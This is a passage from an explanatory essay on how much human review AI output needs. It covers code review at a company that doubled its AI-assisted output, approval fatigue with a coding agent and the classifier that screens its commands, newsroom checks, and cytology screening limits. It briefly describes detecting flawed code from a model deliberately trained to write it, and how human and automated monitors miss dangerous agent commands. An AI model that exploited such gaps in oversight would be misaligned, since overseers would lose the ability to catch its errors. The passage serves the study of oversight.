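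Expert raters need less time for many checks. A doctor may doubt draft B at once but still has to open the record to see whether anyone repeated the blood test. Business Standard reports that Google began building a team of "super raters" with advanced degrees in 2023. Experts' time costs more, so developers have more reason to limit it. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that one OpenAI rating project pays over $50 an hour. At that rate, a fifteen-minute check costs over $12.50, compared with $3.50 at the $14 an hour some of Google's raters earned. Raters on the OpenAI project mainly judge tone and whether an answer addresses the question, and they flag only obvious factual mistakes, so their ratings provide little information about the errors that take longest to find.

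When a computer can check answers and assign rewards automatically, no rater has to judge each answer. The computer can run a program against tests or compare a mathematical result with a known solution. People still spend time writing the tests, but they can reuse them on thousands of attempts. The programming problems in Wen's experiment came with an average of 34 tests each, written by people without a time limit. Rewarding programs for passing only the two simplest tests had the same weakness as hurried rating, because a program could pass both and still be wrong. Many tasks also have no complete test. A computer could check that every blood-test value in a summary appears in the record, but it would have more trouble checking the summary's explanation of why a doctor raised a dose.

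AI-written critiques could save raters the time they spend searching for a flaw. If a summary contains 20 claims and each takes a minute to verify, a rater with three minutes can check only three. With a critique such as "the record contains no HbA1c after the dose change", she can go straight to the claim that matters and confirm or dismiss the criticism herself. False criticisms use up some of the time saved, but a critique that misses the flaw may do more harm, because a rater who checks only the points it raises will miss the flaw too. Language models are also weak at noticing omissions, as Fox and colleagues found when they used them to judge clinical notes.

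Wen and colleagues list critiques among several proposed aids for evaluators, but note that researchers have seldom tested these aids on subtle, misleading errors. Their own attempt to detect wrong programs from a model's internal activity suggests that success with obvious errors is poor evidence that an aid will work on subtle ones. A similar method had almost perfectly recognised flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but the approach did little better than guessing on the programs that had misled Wen's evaluators. A useful trial of critiques would give raters the same three minutes with and without them, on errors that people usually miss, and count both the errors they catch and the sound answers they wrongly reject.

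## What happens when AI produces work faster than people can read it?

A developer who hires raters can decide how many answers to send them, but in a workplace where everyone writes with AI, the amount to review depends on how fast colleagues produce work, and nobody may have planned for it. If the work triples and each reviewer's hours stay the same, the organisation can let a queue build up, find more reviewers, spend less time on each item or let some items through unread. Software companies are the best place to see which of these happens, because their tools record every change, who approved it and when.

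On most software teams, a programmer proposes a code change as a pull request, colleagues read, comment on and approve it, and the programmer then merges it into the product.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, and chose merged pull requests per engineer per month as the measure. The company paid for AI coding tools and didn't limit their use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

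Developers started using AI in different months. The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after first using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Comparing users directly with non-users would have been misleading, because the early users produced far more than their colleagues even before adopting it.

In the researchers' preferred model, a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and at April 2026 levels of use it was 1.46 times its earlier level. The raw average rose more, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month per active developer, because it also reflects everything else that changed at the company. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, so the size of AI's effect is uncertain, and under one alternative method the estimated effect could be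 due to chance. Whatever the cause, reviewers had to deal with the extra work. By the end of the period, about 90% of pull requests carried a company label attributing them to AI.

### Less review for each change

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84% and overtook the human share within months of the announcement.

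Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without a comment, which He and colleagues call silent approvals, stayed at about half of all pull requests, so the typical reviewer gave twice as many as before. That reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month.

For every 100 pull requests the company used to produce, these shares imply roughly the following numbers:

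| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on more changes than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. These figures describe the whole company over time and do not come from the comparison between colleagues, so they cannot show how much of the change in reviewing was due to AI.

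He and colleagues recorded when reviews began and ended, but not how long anyone spent reading, so reading time can only be estimated roughly. People reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, with 1.5 times as many reviewers. If each reviewer kept spending the same number of hours, each review got about 63% of the time it used to get. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the time per line fell to little more than a third of what it was. The real drop may be smaller if reviewers worked longer or used AI to read faster. Developers' activity outside their normal hours did rise, from 7% to 11% of the total.

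Each reviewer commented on three reviews a month however many requests arrived, which suggests that reviewers had a fixed amount of attention to give. Some silent approvals may have followed careful reviews that found nothing wrong. But if most of the extra approvals had been careful, each reviewer would probably have left more comments as the number of reviews rose, unless the extra changes were simpler. Those changes were larger than before, and more of them were new features and bug fixes.

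The company also had a queue. AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. The slowest tenth of all merged changes took at least 66 hours to get from first commit (the first saved piece of work) to merge at the 2025 peak, and this time then fell. But among changes with a commented human review, the slowest tenth still took at least about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The company had sped up mainly by sending a smaller share of its changes through careful review. Late in the period, it began to let some pull requests through with an AI review and an automatic approval.

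### Why didn't more changes go wrong?

The available measures show no rise in faulty code reaching the product, despite the large drop in human review. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of the total than before. He and colleagues also found that in the week after merging an AI-labelled change, authors opened a bug fix 5.3 percentage points more often than after merging another change, and a new feature 4.8 points more often. Authors seem to have been busier after AI-labelled changes, without spending a larger share of their effort on repairs.

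Perhaps much of the earlier review was redundant. Half of all pull requests already got an approval without comment before the surge, and if those approvals rarely stopped a fault, the company lost little by dropping some of them. Automated tests and the code's authors also catch many faults. But the share of changes with a reviewer's comment fell by almost half, so the company cut more than silent approvals. Reviewing also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues, and a loss of that knowledge would not quickly show up in reverts.

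Automated review may have caught the faults that people no longer looked for. An AI reviewer can examine every change, no matter how many there are, and AI reviewed more of the changes as people reviewed fewer. But AI reviewers arrived at about the same time as better coding models and a surge in AI-written code, so we cannot separate the effects of the three in the data. He et al. note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate AI reviewers.

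It is also possible that the harm is slow or that nobody measured it. A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the change, and a team may prefer to patch the fault when AI can write a repair in minutes. There is a hint of this in the growth of bug fixes, which at April 2026 usage levels had reached 2.6 times their earlier number per developer, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers had no access to the company's list of known faults, so they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new. AI tools also write clearer titles, which makes fixes easier to count, but AI-labelled changes were still more likely to be fixes even among clearly titled changes.

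The comparison of follow-up fixes is a poor test of less thorough review. It sets AI-labelled changes against other changes from the same month, and people reviewed both kinds about equally often. If hurried reviewers let more faults through in both, the comparison would still show no difference. It also leaves out faults that a colleague repaired or that surfaced after two weeks. He et al. conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, and say their measures miss outages, other defects and hard-to-maintain code.

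Unmeasured harm is the hardest of these possibilities to rule out because the measures could easily have missed it, but that isn't evidence that it occurred. The company could learn more by having people carefully review a random sample of its changes, in addition to the automated review. If they found few serious faults, the company would have good reason to rely on the automated reviewer for similar changes. It could also switch off the automated reviewer for a separate random sample, drawn from changes where a mistake would do little harm, to see whether the reviewer had been catching anything.

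Other software projects may not follow the same path. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined merged pull requests written by coding agents in public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The share that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, which is also the usual share for human-written pull requests. People seem to have trusted agents too readily at first and then become more careful. Project owners on GitHub may find being careful easier because they usually have no target for merging more changes.

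Even on GitHub, whether agents' changes get more independent review than human ones depends on who counts as an independent reviewer. A developer often starts an agent, reads what it wrote and merges it. Agents' changes get more independent review if this developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues also cite work by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. A project could review more of its changes while each review became more superficial.

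### What reviewers report

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of whom had unusually heavy review loads, and a later survey of a random sample of the company's developers. The survey results are based on answers from 2,590 people, about 9% of those invited, and developers with complaints about reviewing may have been more likely to respond. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews.

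Of those who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews than before and 22% found it easier. Respondents also described how often particular problems occurred:

| Reviewer's experience | At least half the time | More often / less often than before AI |
|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 47% | 60% / 13% |
| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% / 13% |
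| Reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% / 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% / 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% / 26% |
| Someone merged a change before they could review it | 15% | 19% / 14% |

The survey gives good evidence that reviewers feel their reviews have become shallower, but not that skipped reviews have become more common, because the small difference in the last row could be due to chance. Reviewers may also be unaware of many changes that were merged without their review. Some things improved. For example, 47% saw fewer pull requests whose descriptions lacked necessary context, and only 20% saw more.

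One interviewee said of hurried colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another said reviewers used to check code less closely when it came from colleagues whose work was usually sound. But a good record means little if the colleague may not have read what the AI wrote, so this reviewer now gives every change the scrutiny an intern's would need. AI has therefore increased both the number of reviews and the time some of them take.

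In the survey, 71% of respondents agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI tools now remove many small mistakes before a person reviews the work. Others no longer had time to read line by line.

Reviewers who check only a change's design and intent can still evaluate it critically if they know what it was supposed to achieve and can send it back, but they will miss some faults. An interviewee recalled an AI-written change that fixed the intended problem but would have broken the way people normally view their mail. The team noticed this only after merging the change. A reviewer who checked only whether it addressed the right problem could easily have approved it.

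### Reviewing with AI and keeping up

Of the respondents, 82% had used AI to help them review. Among those who rated its effects, 78% said it had made their reviews better and 4% worse, while 68% said it had made them faster and 11% slower. Yet Newman and colleagues found no sign that people who used AI for reviewing had less trouble keeping up, and in fact they had slightly more.

The most likely reason is that people with long queues turn to AI for help, so the correlation does not show that the help is useless. Without it, they might have been further behind. Both sets of answers can also be true if AI shortens each review but more reviews arrive. If a review takes 15 minutes instead of 20 but twice as many arrive, the reviewer spends 50% more time reviewing.

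Reviewers also need to check AI comments. Of the respondents who had encountered AI review, 54% said that it missed important issues at least half the time, and 28% said that its comments were difficult or slow to verify at least that often. After relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient. Newman and colleagues list strategies for the other common problems with AI review, but none for over-reliance.

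The most popular strategies for coping with reviews put more of the work on authors. When respondents picked the two most helpful, 27% chose having authors check their own changes before submitting them, by hand or with an AI tool, and 26% chose more information about what the author intended. Documenting what only experienced staff knew about the code was the choice of 19%, and 11% chose assigning more people or hours to reviewing.

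That last figure may understate how useful extra time is, because fewer respondents had seen an employer try it. If people picked only from strategies they had seen first-hand, about a third of those who had seen more people or hours assigned ranked it in their top two. The share for authors' own checks was about two-thirds, so those checks still rank higher, but the gap is narrower.

In a separate question, respondents ranked eight ways reviewers manage their own attention. Setting aside more time tied for first with being selective about what to look at in a change. Newman and colleagues estimate that each had a 16% chance of being ranked first by a respondent, compared with 12.5% by pure chance, so neither was a clear favourite. All these rankings are opinions, and nobody measured whether reviewers who followed a strategy caught more faults.

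### Approving an agent's commands one by one

Coding agents, which edit files and run commands to carry out a task, can also require a great many small reviews. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user to approve every file it wrote and every command it ran, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

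*The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article, cites an Anthropic figure that users approve 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives a figure of 97% and suggests that manual review can become habitual, though it also says that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

An agreement rate alone, even 97%, doesn't show that users are careless, because careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe. But users reject only about one request in 33, which makes the task unrewarding, and people tend to miss rare targets when they search for them.

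Measuring how often reviewers catch dangerous commands requires a set of commands already known to be dangerous. The software blog Hyrax reports such a test by Anthropic, in which people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, an automatic system that judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%.

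The decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, but people missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have brought a habit of approving from earlier work, or may not have recognised the danger. If they could not tell what a command did, an explanation or enough time to look it up would help them more than a rest.

Hyrax adds that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, and infers that developers read plans carefully but approve single commands by reflex. This is plausible, since plans come up less often than single commands and are easier to understand. But users can also reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds, so the 39%, like the 97%, is not a detection rate.

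In auto mode, the classifier decides most requests in the user's place. Anthropic made auto mode the default for its Pro, Max and Team customers from 14 August 2026 (Mboizi, 2026, *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users*). The test results support this choice if they hold in ordinary use. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through. People reviewing every command would have stopped about 16 of those if they had caught 13.6% of them as well. They might have caught fewer, because a command that gets past a classifier may also look harmless to a person.

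These results come from the company that sells the product. The classifier's 89% figure means little without its false-alarm rate. Fewer interruptions also mean more code to review. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests.

### Two hundred articles a day

Newspapers have a similar problem with volume. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* describes human oversight as under pressure in newsrooms with quite different approaches to governing AI. In *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Trattner (2026) asked three Norwegian news organisations about the burden of human checking. At VG, the country's largest newspaper, an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day, and a person checks every suggestion.

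No single person checks all 200. A second AI model checks them first, and in October 2026 it rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. The journalist then checks what remains, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. Because the work is divided, each journalist gets only a few suggestions a day.

Nobody had timed these checks. The best estimate comes from another newspaper, Bergens Tidende, whose reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day. An AI model writes a short version of each finished story. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, thinks the reporter needs between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to check it, and an editor needs another minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes three to five minutes, so by his estimates using AI saves most of that time when both checks are quick, but little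 or no time when they take about four minutes together.

Vold guesses that one short version in ten needs a correction, usually for clumsy grammar or because it leaves out what the reporter considers the main point. At that rate, a reporter has more reason to keep checking than a programmer who approves hundreds of harmless commands. The newspaper knows of no critical mistake published this way, but one could have gone unnoticed. Trattner discloses that Bergens Tidende and the owner of both newspapers help fund his research centre.

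The reporter can check the short version critically in seconds because she has just written the story. She knows what the short version should contain and can compare the two from memory. Cigna's doctors could not have checked critically that fast. Trattner argues that the effort a check takes depends on how close the checker is to the original work. He contrasts the newspaper with a survey by the software company Workday, in which employees of large companies spent nearly 40% of the time AI had saved them on rework. The comparison is loose, because the survey covered other kinds of document and relied on people's own estimates.

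The reporters have this advantage because Bergens Tidende does not currently let AI write its stories. If it did, a reporter might know her article no better than some programmers know the changes they submit, and she would have to return to her notes and sources before she could judge the story or its summary.

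## How much review time is enough?

The Norwegian reporters can check a summary in seconds because they wrote the story, but a reviewer who is new to the material may need many minutes. Few organisations that use AI seem to have measured how long their reviewers need. Laboratories that screen for cervical cancer have faced the same question for decades, and US law limits how many slides one person may examine in a day.

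### A hundred slides a day

In cervical screening, a cytotechnologist searches a slide of cells under a microscope for abnormal ones. Most slides are normal, so the work resembles checking the outputs of a reliable AI. Roberson (2012), commenting for a cytotechnologists' society, quotes the federal rule that nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours and that laboratories must not use that number as a performance target. Laboratories must also set a limit for each cytotechnologist, based on her performance, and reassess it at least every six months. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard; Cytotechnologist responsibilities* (1992) requires her to document how many slides she examined each day, for any employer, and how many hours she spent on them. Anyone with these records can calculate her average time per slide.

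The US limit of 100 slides in eight hours allows 4.8 minutes per slide. PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, lists daily limits of 80 slides in Canada, 70 in Australia, 25 to 50 in Italy and 32 in the UK. Over the same eight hours, the UK limit would allow 15 minutes per slide. Countries may count slides differently, but the threefold gap between the US and the UK suggests that research alone did not determine the limits.

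The US limit dates from before machines helped with screening. The ThinPrep imaging system scans a slide and picks out 22 small areas, called fields of view, that seem most likely to contain abnormal cells. If the cytotechnologist finds nothing abnormal in them, she can report the slide as negative. Otherwise she must examine the whole slide. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed 200 slides a day with this system in 2003, and later 170 with a competing system, FocalPoint.

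The trials behind those limits were weak evidence that anyone could work that fast for a whole day. *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force* (Elsheikh, 2012), a presentation for the American Society of Cytopathology, gives the highest average in the ThinPrep trial as 230 slides a day. That person screened about 120 slides in only 4.2 hours a day, and the manufacturer scaled the number up to eight hours. The trial also left out the time for checking patients' histories and entering results.

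At 200 slides in eight hours, each slide gets 144 seconds. Elsheikh estimates that handling and aligning a slide takes 48 seconds and the computer records take another 43, which leaves 53 seconds for the 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field. At 100 slides a day, the same work leaves 197 seconds per slide, so halving the number of slides almost quadruples the time for looking at cells.

### What happened when people screened faster

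In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) asked three cytotechnologists using the ThinPrep system to screen slides faster. They worked at their usual pace for three weeks, as fast as they felt was safe for another three, and then towards a goal about 15% higher for two. Their average rose from 88 to 118 slides a day, and their time per slide fell from 5.0 to 3.7 minutes. The cytotechnologists' colleagues screened every slide again.

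The published share of slides reported as abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%, but the counts behind the second figure conflict. The three people's individual totals for the fastest phase add up to 267 abnormal slides out of 3,107, or 8.6%, and a fall of that size would rarely happen by chance. The combined results list 300 abnormal slides, which would be 9.7%, a fall that could easily be due to chance.

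Re-screening found 11 missed abnormal slides from the slowest phase and 21 from the fastest, or 3.8% and 7.0% of the abnormal findings. This difference is not quite significant either. Elsheikh and colleagues point out that re-screening finds only about 30% of missed slides, and that the difference becomes significant if one triples both counts. But tripling the counts adds no new observations, so it doesn't strengthen the evidence.

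The study is more convincing about how people sped up. They examined the whole slide in 20.1% of cases, down from 25.2%. In interviews, they said they had ignored subtle clues that would normally have made them look further. Two used timers to keep pace, and all three came to see their main task as getting through as many slides as possible, although the researchers had set no compulsory minimum. Among slides they still reported as mildly atypical, the share that tested positive for human papillomavirus, the main cause of cervical cancer, rose from 47.6% to 58.6%. This suggests they were reporting only the clearer cases, which signal detection theory would describe as a higher criterion, though they may also have become less able to recognise abnormal cells.

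The study covered three people over eight weeks, which is a small basis for a rule. They also knew that colleagues would re-screen every slide, which may have made them less careful. But Elsheikh's presentation also describes a study by Levi and colleagues that had the same design and used the FocalPoint system. In that study, the workload rose from 77 to 114 slides a day, and the share reported as abnormal fell from 15.5% to 10.5%.

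### What a limit of 70 means

In 2011 the American Society of Cytopathology's task force, which Elsheikh chaired, advised laboratories to keep the average below 70 slides a day and screening to no more than seven hours. In *Statement before the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee*, Birdsong (2012) reported that the American Society for Clinical Pathology had endorsed the advice.

The recommended limit of 70 is less strict than it looks because of how laboratories count slides. A slide counts as 0.5 if the cytotechnologist looks only at the fields the machine selected, and as 1.5 if she then examines the whole slide (Elsheikh, 2015). A cytotechnologist who screens 100 slides and examines 20 of them in full reaches the limit, since 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 1.5 = 70. Over seven hours, she averages 4.2 minutes per slide. The federal limit of 100, counted in the same way, would let her screen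 about 143 slides in eight hours, at 3.4 minutes each. That is faster than the 3.7 minutes per slide at which the three cytotechnologists felt they could not continue.

This way of counting gives people credit for the extra work of checking something suspicious. If every slide counted as one, a cytotechnologist who stopped to examine a slide in full would fall behind. The Home Office could similarly count the time officials need to explain a rejection. The credit may still be too small for a difficult slide, so the task force also recommended fully examining at least 15% of slides, or twice the share with abnormal cells if that is higher.

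Elsheikh also draws on a review that compared earlier studies of the ThinPrep system by workload. Below 60 slides a day, workload made no difference to accuracy. Between 60 and 103 slides, cytotechnologists found more serious abnormalities with the machine than without it, but above 103 this advantage disappeared. Laboratories that differ in workload probably differ in other ways, but the pattern fits the two experiments. In *Automated Cytology Workload*, Gill (2012) welcomed almost any lower limit but warned that changing the limit would not be enough.

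New York State's limit of 80 cervical slides per eight hours of screening, or 6 minutes each, is stricter than the federal one. Proposed revisions in the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) appear to raise the state's limit to 100, or 4.8 minutes each, so rules have not moved steadily towards more time. Under both versions, a laboratory counts only the hours spent examining slides, so someone who screens for half a day may examine only half as many. It must also assess users of a semi-automated device every three months, instead of every six, during their first year with it.

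Newer systems use AI to choose what reviewers see. Innolitics' *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI algorithm* (2024) reproduces the FDA's decision on one such system, made by Hologic. For each slide, a neural network selects 30 main images of cells and cell clusters. The instructions require the reviewer to look at all 30 before interpreting the slide, and to go back to the glass slide if she is uncertain. Under such a requirement, a reviewer who spends only a few seconds on a slide violates the instructions, even if they set no minimum time.

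In the trial, reviewers detected 81.5% of the most serious abnormalities with the AI system and 74.0% with an ordinary microscope, but they also raised more false alarms with the AI. Detection rose from 54.4% to 83.8% in one of the four laboratories and fell from 87.4% to 77.5% in another. An organisation that adopts an AI tool therefore can't assume that its own staff will match another workplace's results or review times.

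### Lines of code and minutes per scan

Programmers also have a rule of thumb for review speed, but it comes mostly from SmartBear, a company that sells code review software. SmartBear studied 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at the technology company Cisco. Its account in CMCrossroads recommends reading fewer than 500 lines an hour and no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, concluded from the same study that reviewers did best at about 300 lines an hour or less. At the company that doubled its output, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. At 300 lines an hour, reviewing it would take 12 minutes instead of 7.

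On his blog, Conley quotes the study's finding that reviews faster than 450 lines an hour had below-average defect density in 87% of cases. This is weak evidence that fast reviewers miss defects. As SmartBear's *Best Practices for Peer Code Review* explains, defect density is the number of defects reviewers found per thousand lines, whether or not there were more to find. A reviewer who reads quickly through simple, sound code will have a low density without having missed anything. A few reviews with very high densities can also raise the average so much that most reviews fall below it, whatever their speed.

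A better comparison would allow for differences between programmers and programs. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) attempted this by estimating the effect of review speed while controlling for several other factors. They used records of 371 and 246 programs whose developers had reviewed their own work. In *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which used data from courses in the same method, developers who reviewed their designs found 53% of the defects introduced during design. A time budget should therefore not assume that even a disciplined review will catch nearly every defect.

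Radiology has evidence on both hurried and unhurried reading. In a pilot study by Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015), radiologists who read scans at twice their normal speed made more major misses. *Computed tomographic colonography* analysed 4,862 colon scans. Radiologists spent an average of 30.5 minutes on each scan they called normal. Those who took longer found more polyps, but each 16% increase in reading time (about five minutes at that average) went with only a 1% increase in the detection rate.

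The study compared different radiologists, so the slower ones may simply have been more conscientious. Still, one would expect only a small gain from people who already take half an hour, because detection usually rises quickly at first and then levels off. It would help an employer to know where its own reviewers are on that curve.

### Measuring the curve

An organisation can find out with seeded errors. For the doctor's medical summaries, a trial could work as follows:

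1. Careful reviewers collect summaries that they have checked against the full records, and insert errors of the kinds the AI really makes. Some should be visible only in the record, like the wrong reason for the metformin increase.
2. The organisers assign each summary at random to a time limit of 2, 5, 10 or 20 minutes. Other doctors then review the summaries, with access to the records.
3. The organisers count the seeded errors that doctors caught and the sound summaries that they wrongly rejected at each limit.
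4. They plot detection against time and draw a curve through the points.

The trial needs to include many errors, because with only 50 at each time limit, a measured detection rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. It will also overstate reviewers' detection rate if errors are much more common than in ordinary work, since people miss more of what they rarely see. Few workplaces have such data. Even cytology laboratories seldom use slides with known answers as controls, according to CAP Today's *Imaging systems, workload limits, and screening accuracy*.

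### From a curve to a number of minutes

The numbers in the rest of this calculation are assumptions, chosen to show how it works. Suppose the share of errors that reviewers detect after $t$ minutes is

$$\text{detection}(t) = D\,(1 - e^{-kt})$$

$D$ is the share of errors reviewers would find with unlimited time, and $k$ determines how fast they approach that share. With $D = 0.9$ and $k = 0.3$, reviewers never find 10% of the errors. They find half of the detectable errors in the first 2.3 minutes, half of the remaining detectable errors in the next 2.3 minutes, and so on.

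Let $p$ be the share of outputs that contain an error, $L$ the loss from each missed error and $c$ the cost of a minute of review. The expected cost per output is

$$\text{cost}(t) = pL\,[1 - \text{detection}(t)] + ct$$

More time reduces the first part and increases the second. Another minute is worth paying for as long as it prevents more loss than it costs. The best time is the point where the two are equal, so that $pLDk\,e^{-kt} = c$, which gives

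$$t^* = \frac{1}{k}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{pLDk}{c}\right)$$

If 5% of outputs contain an error, a missed error costs $2,000 and a reviewer costs $1.50 a minute, the fraction in brackets is 18 and the best time is about 9.6 minutes. The costs per output at different times are:

| Minutes | Errors detected | Loss from missed errors | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $100.00 | $0.00 | $100.00 |
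| 2 | 41% | $59.39 | $3.00 | $62.39 |
| 5 | 70% | $30.08 | $7.50 | $37.58 |
| 9.6 | 85% | $15.05 | $14.40 | $29.45 |
| 15 | 89% | $11.00 | $22.50 | $33.50 |

With these numbers, reviewing for too little time costs more than reviewing for too long. Stopping at 5 minutes costs about $8 more per output than stopping at the best time, and continuing to 15 minutes costs about $4 more.

If the AI improves and only 0.5% of outputs contain an error, the best review time falls to about 2 minutes. Reviewers would then catch only 40% of the errors, and each review would save the organisation about $1 compared with no review. Below an error rate of about 0.28%, the formula gives a negative time, which means that even the first seconds of review cost more than they save. The best time depends on the loss from a missed error as much as on the error rate. If a missed error cost $20,000, the best time at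 a 0.5% error rate would again be 9.6 minutes per output.

### When the reviewer does not bear the loss

A reviewer who decides for herself when to stop will weigh what a missed error costs her. Suppose she is paid per output, values her time at $1.50 a minute, and bears a tenth of the $2,000 loss through complaints and damage to her reputation. She does best to spend 2 minutes on each output, the same as for the more accurate AI, although 5% of outputs still contain errors. The total cost per output, including the loss to others, is about $63 instead of $29. If she bears less than an eighteenth of the loss, she does best to approve everything unread.

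Paying a reviewer by the hour largely removes her reason to hurry, but a target for finished outputs restores it. *Radiology reporting* notes that hospitals have come to measure radiology departments by how fast they deliver reports, often without considering the reports' quality. A department head measured this way has the same incentive to favor speed as a reviewer with an output target.

Employers can make this mistake too. If a hospital counts only its legal costs in $L$, it leaves out most of the harm to patients, and the formula gives too little review time. To protect patients, $L$ has to include everyone's losses.

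### How many reviewers?

An organisation can calculate how many reviewers it needs from the review time per output and the number of outputs it produces. At 9.6 minutes each, reviewing 1,000 outputs a day takes 160 hours. If a person can do six hours of careful reviewing in a working day, the organisation needs 27 reviewers. They would catch about 42 of the 50 errors expected each day.

Six hours of review a day is also an assumption, but a full working day would be unrealistic. Elsheikh's presentation reports a survey of 312 cytotechnologists, who spent five to six hours a day screening and another 1 to 1.5 hours at the computer. A manager who divides 160 hours by eight instead of six would hire 20 people, who would have only 7.2 minutes for each output.

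Now suppose the organisation has ten reviewers, with 60 hours between them. If they reviewed every output, they would have 3.6 minutes for each and, under the formula, would catch about 30 errors. If they spent the full 9.6 minutes on each output instead, they would review only 375 and catch about 16. Short reviews of every output catch more because reviewers find errors fastest in the first minutes.

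### When a sample beats a glance

The calculation changes if a reviewer has to do some work before she can find any error, such as opening the patient's record, finding the right visit and working out what the summary is about.

Suppose this set-up takes four minutes, and detection follows the same curve afterwards. If the ten reviewers spent 3.6 minutes on each of the 1,000 outputs, they would catch none of the 50 errors. If they instead spent eight minutes on each of 450 randomly chosen outputs, they would have four useful minutes per output and catch about 14 errors.

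The other 550 outputs would take effect unread and contain 27 or 28 errors, and the reviewers would miss another 8 in the sample. The organisation should record which outputs nobody checked, so that no one later assumes they were reviewed. If it can't accept that many unchecked outputs, it can hire more people, produce fewer outputs or make the set-up quicker. With enough staff, the best time per output would be 13.6 minutes, four for the set-up and 9.6 for the search. That would take 38 reviewers instead of 27. Software that opened the relevant part of the record next to each claim could remove the need for many of the 11 extra reviewers.

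Set-up time matters most when errors are rare. At an error rate of 0.5%, each review saved only about $1, so a 45-second set-up would make routine review a net loss. Reviewing a sample is then useful mainly for measuring how often the AI is wrong. If reviewers find 14 errors in 450 outputs and catch 63% of seeded errors, the sample probably contained about 22 errors, an error rate of roughly 5%. The organisation can use that estimate to update the formula or to decide whether to stop using the AI.

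Cytology laboratories already take such a sample. New York requires an experienced colleague or a pathologist to re-examine 10% of the cervical slides that a cytotechnologist called negative. If re-screening finds about 30% of missed abnormalities, as Elsheikh and colleagues assume, re-screening a random 10% of slides would catch only about 3% of them. The sample can show that a cytotechnologist's work is getting worse, but it protects few of the patients whose slides were misread.

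The best review time depends on $pL$, so reviewers should spend longer on outputs where an error is more likely or would do more harm, such as a changed dose. They should still check some outputs at random, because an organisation that examines only the outputs it considers risky will not learn about errors in the rest.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula doesn't account for fatigue. The Cisco study recommends stopping code review after 60 to 90 minutes, and Elsheikh cites evidence that most cytotechnologists become less accurate after four hours. If fatigue halved $k$ to 0.15, detection after 9.6 minutes would fall from 85% to 69%, and the best review time would rise to 14.6 minutes. If every output gets the same review time, reviewers will therefore miss more errors in the afternoon unless they take breaks or switch to other work.

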